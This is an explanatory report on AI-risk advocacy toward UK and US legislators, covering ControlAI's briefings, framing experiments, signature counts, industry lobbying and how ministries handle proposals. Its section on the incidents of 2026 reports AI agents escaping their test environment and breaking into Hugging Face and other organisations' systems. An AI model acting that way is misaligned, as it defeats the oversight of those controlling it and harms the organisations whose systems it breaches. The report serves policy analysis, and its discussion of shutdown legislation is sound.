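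ControlAI's statement used the word "extinction" and 100 politicians signed it, which disproves the prediction that nobody would. We don't know whether the word helped, because ControlAI did not offer a milder text to a comparable group. A milder text might have attracted 200 signatures, or the same 100 sooner, but those signatures might have meant less, since a politician can support "responsible AI" without committing to anything.

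Factors other than the wording could explain the number of supporters. García Martínez says that growth sped up after the first 40 or 50, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. She also thinks that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made the subject feel more urgent. The first ten or so supporters signed when few of their colleagues had, so they are better evidence about the wording than the last fifty.

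The text is also milder than people assume. Its first sentence is only a report that others have called preventing extinction a priority, which is true whatever the reader thinks of AI. A cautious MP could sign because those people deserve a hearing and because the request repeats something the government had already promised. García Martínez takes a signature to mean that the parliamentarian understands the issue and cares about it. That may be true of most signatories, but the wording does not require it.

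ControlAI could test the word "extinction" fairly easily by randomly sending half of the next offices a version that replaces it with "catastrophic harm", and comparing the number of signatures and what the signatories do over the following six months. García Martínez does not favour changing a core message on early feedback, and says she needs far more evidence to reconsider an idea she cares about deeply. This kept the campaign from giving in to a handful of discouraging comments, but it would also make the campaign slow to notice if the message were failing.

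She also argues for keeping one message to preserve trust, because if a group changes its argument to please one party, people will notice the inconsistency and stop believing it. A group can still give several reasons, as ControlAI's own statement does with its three, provided it gives every audience the same ones. Those reasons can include Baum's near-term arguments as well as extinction.

### Borrowed authority

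The warning at the start of ControlAI's text comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. It says "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential scientists in the field, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Wasil, who helped draft the statement, had expected little from another open letter. He began citing it in his meetings as soon as it came out, and later judged the statement far more influential than much of his other work.

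In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains why she shows parliamentarians a signed statement that AI could cause human extinction instead of making the claim herself. If she makes the claim, the parliamentarian asks "How so?", and she has to defend an alarming idea as a stranger from a campaign group. If she hands over the statement, the parliamentarian reads the list of signatories and begins to wonder why the people building the technology are worried about it. She can then explain how AI systems work to someone who wants to know. The names also help the parliamentarian later, when a colleague or journalist asks why they took a position.

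The statement gives no probability of extinction, no account of how it would happen and no policy. This is partly why it is useful, since people who disagree about all three could sign it. For the same reason, it doesn't show support for any particular law, and an advocate who also wants a ban on superintelligence has to argue for the ban separately. An MP can take Altman's signature as evidence that he considered the risk a priority in 2023, but not as evidence of whether he would accept binding rules. The list of signatories also leaves out the scientists who disagree.

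Some parliamentarians reply that company heads have an interest in hype, since a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but answers that many of the warnings come from people without that interest. Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a broader complaint, that talk of extinction attracts investment and lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation. It replies that executives behave this way in many profitable industries, so talk of extinction need not be the cause.

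Both answers are a stronger defence of the warning than of the executives who signed it. An MP can reasonably ignore Altman's signature and still take Hinton's and Bengio's seriously. A campaign that expects suspicion would do better to lead with the scientists, although García Martínez finds that some parliamentarians react most strongly to the AI developers' signatures.

Politicians also respond to the government's own statements. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and García Martínez quotes him in briefings. A governing-party backbencher who repeats a minister's warning is unlikely to look eccentric.

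Polls can show politicians that voters support regulation. In a survey by ControlAI and YouGov, 79 per cent of people in Britain supported a national AI regulator, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. García Martínez says politicians generally received the figures well, though some care more about polls than others. ControlAI was itself arguing for regulation, and few people would reject proof of safety when the question mentions no drawbacks. The figures show that an MP can support regulation without offending voters, but they do not show that anyone will decide their vote on the issue.

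All of this evidence that borrowed authority works comes from the people who use it, and an experiment on the American public gives some reason for caution. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 people messages about AI's effects on the environment and found that it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But energy use is a more ordinary subject than extinction, and an unnamed scientist is less impressive than a Nobel laureate, so famous signatories may still matter to politicians.

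### Experiments that compare framings

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an extinction framing against a milder one on legislators or officials. In the closest earlier experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021 and found that an ethical framing engaged them as much as an economic one. This suggests that politicians respond to more than economic arguments. But the experiment did not include an extinction framing, and it took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had thought about AI.

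Messages about extinction did badly in recent experiments on members of the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a larger trial, which the British research group Social Change Lab reported in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14.

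These findings fit poorly with Nathan and Hyams's conclusion, drawn from interviews, that the language of catastrophe would put off officials and help with the public. Since then, the British public has responded weakly to such language, while more than 100 parliamentarians have put their names to it. The comparison is loose, because the parliamentarians had a long conversation with an advocate and the public read a text. Parliamentarians can also act on the risk of extinction, for example by questioning a minister, whereas most people can only sign a petition.

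*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts this difference. It credits ControlAI's approach in Parliament but recommends talking about nearer harms to build public pressure. A campaign that followed this advice would still need to keep to García Martínez's rule of giving everyone the same message, because MPs read what campaigns tell their constituents. It could do so by mentioning both kinds of harm to both audiences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, contrary to critics' frequent claim that extinction warnings distract from present problems.

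## Briefing legislators and their staff

Groups usually reach legislators through briefings, meetings in which outsiders explain an issue to a legislator or an aide and then make a request. Two advocates have described holding many such meetings about AI. Akash Wasil met congressional staffers in Washington in May and June 2023, and Leticia García Martínez briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI from September 2024. Both were assessing their own work, and ControlAI's figures come from the group itself or from people close to it.

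### Getting a meeting

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people, so she began cold-emailing the others. More of them accepted a 45-minute briefing than she had expected. If someone didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thinks getting a reply often depends on the email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested, and she asked for an introduction if she had trouble reaching them herself.

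Cold emails work partly because parliamentarians have few staff. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. An outsider can offer to explain AI for free, which nobody in the office has time to do. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks.

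Congressional offices are larger, but Wasil found much the same ignorance there. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he describes staffers with a hundred priorities who were desperate for someone to tell them what a large language model was. Another American advocate, whom García Martínez quotes, met staff from at least five congressional offices in December 2024 who were surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

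In a small office, an MP convinced by an argument in March may also have forgotten it by May if no one is responsible for acting on it. García Martínez therefore leaves out most technical detail and uses lines that a parliamentarian can repeat to a constituent, such as "AI is grown, not built". Wasil thought that just hearing the same idea several times could lead staffers to give it higher priority. However, this favours whoever can afford to come back most often, which is easier for technology companies than for a small charity.

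### The meeting and the request

Before a briefing, García Martínez searches Hansard, the official record of debates, for what the parliamentarian has said about AI. Two people from ControlAI usually attend. They explain how developers train AI systems and why that makes the systems hard to control, and they try to find out what the parliamentarian already assumes. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. García Martínez suggests responding to this by asking whether boards always function perfectly.

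García Martínez found that parliamentarians' personal backgrounds mattered more than their party, though she had expected the parties to react differently. Those who had studied computer science, or had worked on environmental problems that no country can solve alone, had different conversations from those who had not.

A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through one explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A backbencher cannot regulate AI, but can sign a statement, question a minister, apply for a debate or put their name to an amendment. García Martínez now mentions these options earlier in her meetings. ControlAI first asks parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement, and later asks for speeches and parliamentary action.

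A signature also helps show whether a parliamentarian is interested or just being polite. Parliamentarians seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez gives more weight to signatures, introductions and offers to sponsor events than to compliments. Wasil was equally wary of the gratitude he received. He looked for staffers who sent him drafts their offices were working on or introduced him to others, in two cases to a member of Congress. This happened in a minority of meetings, but he thinks those meetings produced most of the benefit.

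A poor briefing can also do damage that staffers are too polite to reveal. Before approaching Congress, Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most called the work important and neglected, but one prominent figure explicitly told him not to do it. Some feared that awkward or alarmist newcomers would make staffers less willing to listen to anyone else on the subject. Wasil considered this fear reasonable but thought it had made his colleagues too hostile to new efforts. The fear is hard to test, because a staffer who found a visitor foolish would still thank him and then stop answering emails, and the next group to write would not know why. Wasil suggests practising in meetings where less is at stake and role-playing with policymakers who will give blunt feedback. García Martínez advises people to admit when a question is outside their expertise, since parliamentarians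 meet confident salespeople every week.

### What ControlAI's numbers show

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staffers attended the other 14. Of the sample, 42 per cent were MPs, 35 per cent peers and 22 per cent members of the devolved legislatures. Reaching the legislator in nine meetings out of ten is unusual for a group that began with cold emails. Small offices probably helped, because they have fewer aides to stand in for the member.

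In May 2025, the share of briefed legislators who then publicly supported the campaign was about one in three. A year later it was 48.5 per cent, according to a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. They exclude politicians who already supported the campaign before the meeting and anyone who signed without a meeting.

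The rise was steeper than the two percentages suggest, because the second includes the early meetings. A third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians is about 24 signatures, and lgonza and the co-author report a rate of 48.5 per cent over 160 meetings, which is about 78. The later 90 meetings would then have produced some 54 signatures, a rate of 60 per cent. This calculation is rough, since one figure counts people and the other counts meetings, and some people who heard the argument early may have signed late. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that the briefings became more persuasive. Later meetings more often came through introductions, and supporters tend to introduce colleagues who they think will agree.

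By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. If about 78 signed after a briefing, more than 40 signed without one. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to their representatives, but lgonza and the co-author credit these with only five to ten signatures. Most of the others who signed without a briefing presumably replied to ControlAI's own emails or followed a colleague.

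García Martínez describes growth in three phases. The first few supporters were the hardest to win. Once the campaign had about 10, more joined at a steady rate as the briefings continued, until it had 40 to 50. After that, she says, the campaign began to spread by itself. The totals partly support her account. The campaign seems to have grown from about two dozen signatures in May 2025 to more than 100 in December, while she was giving briefings no faster than before.

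Her claim in early 2026 that the message was "spreading faster and faster" fits the signature count less well. The count grew by roughly 11 a month between May and December 2025, but by only about five a month over the next five months. The most receptive parliamentarians may have already signed, and ControlAI had also begun asking its supporters for more than a signature.

### From signatures to parliamentary action

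A parliamentarian can sign in a minute and never mention AI again, so counting signatures is a weaker test of support than looking at what signatories do when asked for something harder.

In December 2025, according to García Martínez, some MPs called in debates and newspaper articles for a ban on superintelligence for the foreseeable future. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the subject in two debates, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. Lords debates of this kind rarely end in a vote, but a minister has to reply. In February 2026, the peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath made the case publicly in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, and named ControlAI among the organisations behind the call for a ban.

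It is less clear how far ControlAI caused the debates. García Martínez writes that members raised the threat in them. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says the group's coalition "led to" them, and lgonza and the co-author say ControlAI "spearheaded" them. Each claim is stronger than the one before, but no more evidence supports it. Some of this work also went beyond the statement people had signed, which asks for regulation, so signatories had not agreed to a prohibition.

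The hardest request before the summer of 2026 was for an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed new clause 12 (NC12), which he had drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

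Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that NC12 would also have required data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and would have let them challenge a shutdown order in the High Court. Eleven MPs from three parties supported it, including the former science minister George Freeman, but the government did not. Even if all eleven had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who had signed it by May. The House of Commons evidently did not adopt the clause, since peers were proposing the same powers again by September.

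In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He and a colleague testified. Other witnesses included Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American work; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The witness list is good evidence that ControlAI and its allies were heard, but weaker evidence that they caused the hearings, because a committee studying AI might have invited Tegmark anyway.

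### Congress in 2023, and a law it had just passed

Wasil's meetings began as a side project while he was working for the Center for AI Safety on its reply to a government request for comments about AI accountability. He wanted to know what policymakers would think of his ideas, so he sent a short email to congressional staffers who handled technology policy, and had 50 to 70 meetings in two months. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

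In about 10 per cent of offices, staffers said their member was very interested and was considering introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Wasil judged that about four staffers, or 6 to 8 per cent of his meetings, both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation forward. ControlAI's conversion rate of nearly half measures something different, since Wasil asked nobody to sign anything and did not count sympathetic contacts who had no influence.

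Wasil came to think that most of the trip's value lay in finding those four people and starting relationships with them. On this view, briefings are as much a way to find allies as to persuade people. He found no trait, such as party or region, that predicted who would be sympathetic, so an advocate has to hold dozens of meetings to find them. ControlAI's later American campaign also met more staff than members. According to lgonza and a co-author, it reached 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee.

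Wasil also warned that Congress passes few bills and that a bill can die at many stages. But Congress had passed one on catastrophic risk five months before his trip. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, the two most senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. It became law that December as part of the defence bill, which carries many smaller measures because Congress passes it every year.

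The Act gave the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency a year to report on global catastrophic risks and required a new report every ten years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

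It is much harder to say what outside groups contributed to the Act. Researchers had long urged governments to assess such risks together, but a statute does not record whose idea it was, and its resemblance to earlier proposals is weak evidence that they inspired it. RAND clearly contributed, but only after the law had passed. The Act also had an advantage over most proposals on AI because it required officials to write reports and plans and placed no restrictions on companies.

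### Industry lobbying

Wasil had found Congress unusually open-minded in 2023 and wondered how long that would last. By spring 2024, a loose alliance led by IBM and Meta was telling legislators that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would let China overtake America. The alliance also included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the billionaire Charles Koch and some smaller AI companies.

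Some members of Congress became more sceptical. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI frightened him and called for regulation. According to lgonza and a co-author, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI began its campaign. But by 2024, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, Lieu said that fear was not enough reason to legislate and that he needed to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He opposed licences for advanced AI and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the danger.

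The timing suggests that lobbying had an effect, but legislators also had ordinary reasons for doubt. Lieu's question was fair, and a one-sentence warning about extinction did not answer it. The companies may have succeeded partly by pressing an objection that many members already had.

AI companies can hold more meetings with legislators than ControlAI can. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes. Many of them would have worked on tax, competition or government contracts, so the figure overstates the lobbying on AI safety, but ControlAI had only about one person in Washington. Investors and companies were also preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians they considered unhelpful to AI development. A member who opposes these donors may lose their seat, a risk they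 don't run by ignoring a briefing.

In Britain, companies focus their lobbying on ministers rather than backbenchers. Even so, several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

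#### Congress

American legislators responded within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that by 23 July Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk. Six House members from both parties also proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models. OpenAI had now described a harm of the kind Lieu had asked about two years earlier, when he wanted to know what a law would prevent.

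Many people in Congress, including Lieu, were already uneasy about AI before July. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Members there were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed government testing of powerful models.

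Coxon's resignation appears to have influenced senators too. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites anonymous sources who said the resignation was the main reason Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. After advocates had spent years asking for meetings, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

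Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bills would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. On this point, they differ from the draft bill that ControlAI had been sharing with congressional offices of both parties. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes that draft as banning superintelligence while letting other AI development continue.

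More detailed bills came later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged in *The strongest AI bills yet* that there were three serious proposals for a federal regulator of advanced AI by December. The strongest would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Obernolte, who had been sceptical in 2024, had co-written the original version of another bill but had not put his name to the stricter revision.

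House members also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, to help legislators respond when AI systems malfunction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, suggest another reason for the activity. In an exit poll at the November midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The question combined two issues, and a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion on rogue agents, but the result still gives politicians good reason to pay attention to both.

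#### Westminster

In Britain, ControlAI had texts and sponsors ready. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. It was a private member's bill, which comes from an ordinary MP rather than the government. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the bill followed the summer's incidents and defines superintelligence by its ability to make human authorities ineffective. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

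That letter is the best evidence so far against the complaint that a signature shows little commitment. It asks for a ban, which is a much larger request than regulation, and only 93 people in Westminster had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May. It isn't clear how many people signed both, or how many would have signed the letter without the events of July.

The government said a ban was not the right approach. It also rejected the shutdown powers proposed by the peers, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because people elsewhere could keep using the same systems. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected Sobel's bill to make little progress after its second reading, which Parliament had scheduled for 13 November.

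The government then acted on a smaller point, saying on 12 October that it would explore strengthening the cyber security bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment. Jack Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* also links the attack to three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on legal powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

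The government's clause covers much less than NC12. It lets officials gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but Miller, whose company works on AI security, says that reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as far-reaching because it would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both readings may be right, since the clause could give the government wide powers to investigate accidents without any power to prevent them.

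The House of Commons also scheduled a debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November, its first on the subject in the main chamber. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who was to lead it, cited the hacking incidents and the engineer's resignation when he argued for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Before July, backbenchers had already secured a debate on the risks of advanced AI in Westminster Hall, Parliament's secondary debating room.

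#### Incidents or briefings

The incidents probably influenced more legislators than the briefings did, and certainly influenced them faster. ControlAI spent well over a year collecting 125 signatures without getting a concession from the British government, but the government amended its own bill three months after OpenAI's disclosure. Even Miotti, who has good reason to credit his own campaign, wrote that Coxon's warning had caused legislators around the world to "wake up".

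Briefings had more influence on what legislators proposed. Sobel introduced NC12 four months before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack, and peers later revived its shutdown powers. His September bill was also ControlAI's work. This is close to what John Kingdon would have predicted, with a crisis creating an opportunity for a group that already had a solution. But ministers took up neither text, so ControlAI's preparation produced bills it could promote but no law.

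Nobody can separate the two causes completely, because the same months brought an election in the United States and a change in the industry's position. In September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety rules, so legislators who had worried about opposing the industry had less to fear. ControlAI could use its own records to compare the MPs it had briefed before July with similar MPs who had never replied to its emails, and count how many in each group signed the September letter. MPs who accepted a meeting were probably more interested to begin with, so a higher share of signatures among them would not prove that the briefings worked. But if they were no more likely to sign, it would be hard to credit the briefings with what happened after July.

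## Working with ministers and civil servants

By the autumn of 2026 ControlAI had a draft bill and dozens of parliamentary supporters, but the clause on AI agents that went into the cyber security bill came from the government. Most British policy starts like this, as options that civil servants draft for a minister. An outside group that works with officials can influence those options, but mostly in private, so it struggles to show that it made a difference.

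### How advice reaches a minister

Nearly every subject in a British ministry has a particular official responsible for it, often a fairly junior one who has been in the post for only a year or two. This official reads the research, answers letters on the subject and writes to the minister when a decision is due. The paper that goes to the minister, called a submission, usually runs to a few pages and sets out the decision needed, the deadline, the options with their costs and legal risks, and a recommendation. Lawyers, finance staff and senior officials comment on it before the private office, which manages the minister's time and papers, passes it to the minister.

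An outside proposal is most likely to succeed if it reaches the responsible official while they are still listing the options. Ministers who like a think tank's idea seldom approve it immediately. They ask for advice, and the idea goes to the same official. If that official has never heard of the group or thinks the idea is unworkable, they will probably advise the minister to do nothing.

Officials also write a briefing for the minister before a meeting and a note of the discussion afterwards. *FOI2025-00300*, a release by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under the Freedom of Information Act, includes both papers for a meeting between Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and the competition regulator. A group that explains its request to officials first is less likely to face a minister whose briefing contains only reasons to refuse.

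Ministers also appoint special advisers, who can give the party-political advice that civil servants cannot. Special advisers comment on submissions, and they can stop a proposal that would embarrass the government or revive one that fits a manifesto promise. They cannot authorise spending, and they lose their jobs when their minister does. If a proposal affects other departments, the minister has to write to colleagues for their agreement. A biosecurity measure may need the consent of the ministers for health, defence, science and the environment, and any of them can delay it.

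The responsible official can also change suddenly. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* says that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and that a new AI Taskforce would serve the prime minister. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to an enlarged business department. A group that wanted both binding rules and better testing of AI models had to deal with two ministries instead of one. Critics cited in Verdict feared the move would slow existing work and blur responsibility for it, while supporters thought a more powerful minister would win more money for science.

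### Costs, owners and deadlines

The Treasury has a team that watches each department's spending. Departments can spend their budgets on most things without asking, but they need its consent for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", where "repercussive" means likely to set a costly precedent. A new institute for extreme risks would need consent because it would be novel, however little it cost. Preparedness also looks inefficient in an ordinary year. The Institute for Government found that a focus on efficiency had left the UK with less healthcare capacity than similar countries when the pandemic began.

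Every few years the Treasury holds a spending review, in which departments bid for their budgets. If a proposal misses the review, departments have to fund it with money already allocated to something else. In 2021 Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, opened a review in early September and announced three years of budgets on 27 October. Ord and colleagues had published *Future Proof* on 2 June, which gave officials three months to work its proposals into their bids.

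A spending bid needs a price, and *Future Proof* gives one for 10 of the 19 recommendations in its summary table. These total about £53 million a year, plus a one-off £3 million, though the table may count some items twice. Computing power for AI safety research makes up about two-thirds of the annual total. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, wrote in an endorsement that the cost of many of the changes would be "a rounding error in any Spending Review". A minister who can win only a few arguments with the Treasury may not want to use one on a sum as small as £600,000, but a department can often find that much in its existing budget.

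A proposal also needs to say who would carry it out. Ord and colleagues suggested that either the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, or the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, should monitor progress in AI. For biosecurity they preferred a new national centre but accepted that the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job. When a proposal names an existing body, an official can ask that body whether it wants the work, which is much easier than setting up a new one.

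The government had also promised an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review. In a press release from the Future of Humanity Institute, CLTR's chief executive, Angus Mercer, asked ministers to put extreme risks "at the very heart" of all three. Officials writing a strategy to a deadline need material, and a workable proposal that arrives then saves them time.

The argument for giving a proposal a cost, an owner and a timetable is based on how ministries work, not on a comparison of otherwise similar proposals. One of the cheapest ideas in *Future Proof* shows the limits of this argument. Ord and colleagues wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so strict that no system then in development would have met it. The change would have cost almost nothing and had an obvious owner. But in 2024 the government told a House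 of Lords committee that it did not intend to adopt an official definition. Its objection was probably not about money, because a definition could have restricted which weapons Britain developed and what it could argue in treaty negotiations.

### *Future Proof* and the strategies that followed

CLTR's founders had worked in government. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and had advised and written speeches in the secretary of state's office. Before that he was a senior manager at a public affairs consultancy. According to her profile at the Centre, Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office.

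Their experience probably explains much of the layout of *Future Proof*. The summary table uses traffic-light colours to rate how much attention the government was already paying to each subject, with AI at amber and biosecurity between amber and red. Each recommendation in the main text has a short paragraph headed "Why this matters", which an official could adapt for a submission. The executive summary ends by inviting readers to meet the experts or arrange a workshop.

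The press release had a different audience. Its list of main recommendations starts with more caution over "gain of function" research, meaning experiments that make pathogens more infectious or deadly. This recommendation is not among the 19 in the table and has no cost or owner listed. But journalists were already writing about the subject in June 2021, when the theory that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory was in the news.

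The government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021 and its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. The table compares the AI and biosecurity proposals in *Future Proof* with what the government then promised. For AI, the table uses the strategy's governance chapter, which covers long-term risk.

| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Price | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
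| Track progress in AI | £600,000 a year | To work towards more precise and timely monitoring |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million a year | To evaluate the technical expertise that government has |
| Free computing power for AI safety research | £35 million a year | To evaluate "the value of research infrastructure" |
| More AI safety research | None | A research programme whose emphasis on AI theory would support safety |
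| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | None | Nothing specific |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their use | £200,000 a year | New safety guidance for public servants and a plan for checking AI systems |
| Redefine lethal autonomous weapons | None | To publish the Ministry of Defence's approach to using AI |
| Make one body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million a year | A lead minister and a taskforce |
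| Prize for identifying unknown pathogens by genetic sequencing | £3 million once | A national biosurveillance network, but no prize |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1 million a year | A Biosecurity Leadership Council |
| Screen all DNA orders and regulate synthesis machines | None | Work on responsible innovation, with voluntary screening guidance in 2024 |

#### The AI strategy

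The closest match is one sentence in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*. It commits the Office for AI, then in charge of AI policy, to coordinating work across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including the state of technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. *Future Proof* had asked for action on all three. The next action listed is to work with defence officials and leading researchers on how to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government also wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", where general intelligence means human-level abilities across most subjects. Few governments had put anything like this in an official strategy by 2021.

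But the government had answered requests for money and staff with promises to assess and evaluate. Ord and colleagues wanted £600,000 a year for a team to track AI progress, and the strategy's governance chapter sets neither a budget nor a deadline for this. The government did promise a white paper on AI regulation in early 2022, but didn't publish it until March 2023. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh nevertheless welcomed the strategy in a joint statement, particularly its call for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges.

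The resemblance does not prove that *Future Proof* was the source. The passage on long-term risk cites no outside work. The government credits its AI Council, a group of independent experts, with a "key role" in the strategy. Ord had also advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, so an official could have taken the idea from a conversation with him or from his book. Officials may already have held this view and found useful wording in *Future Proof*, or CLTR may have persuaded them in private before it published anything.

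Drafts of the strategy would be better evidence. The case for CLTR's influence would be stronger if a version from before June 2021 lacked the passage and a later one had it, and an email in which an official asked CLTR for wording would nearly prove it. An official who worked on the strategy could also say where the passage came from, but may give CLTR too much credit out of politeness if they still work together.

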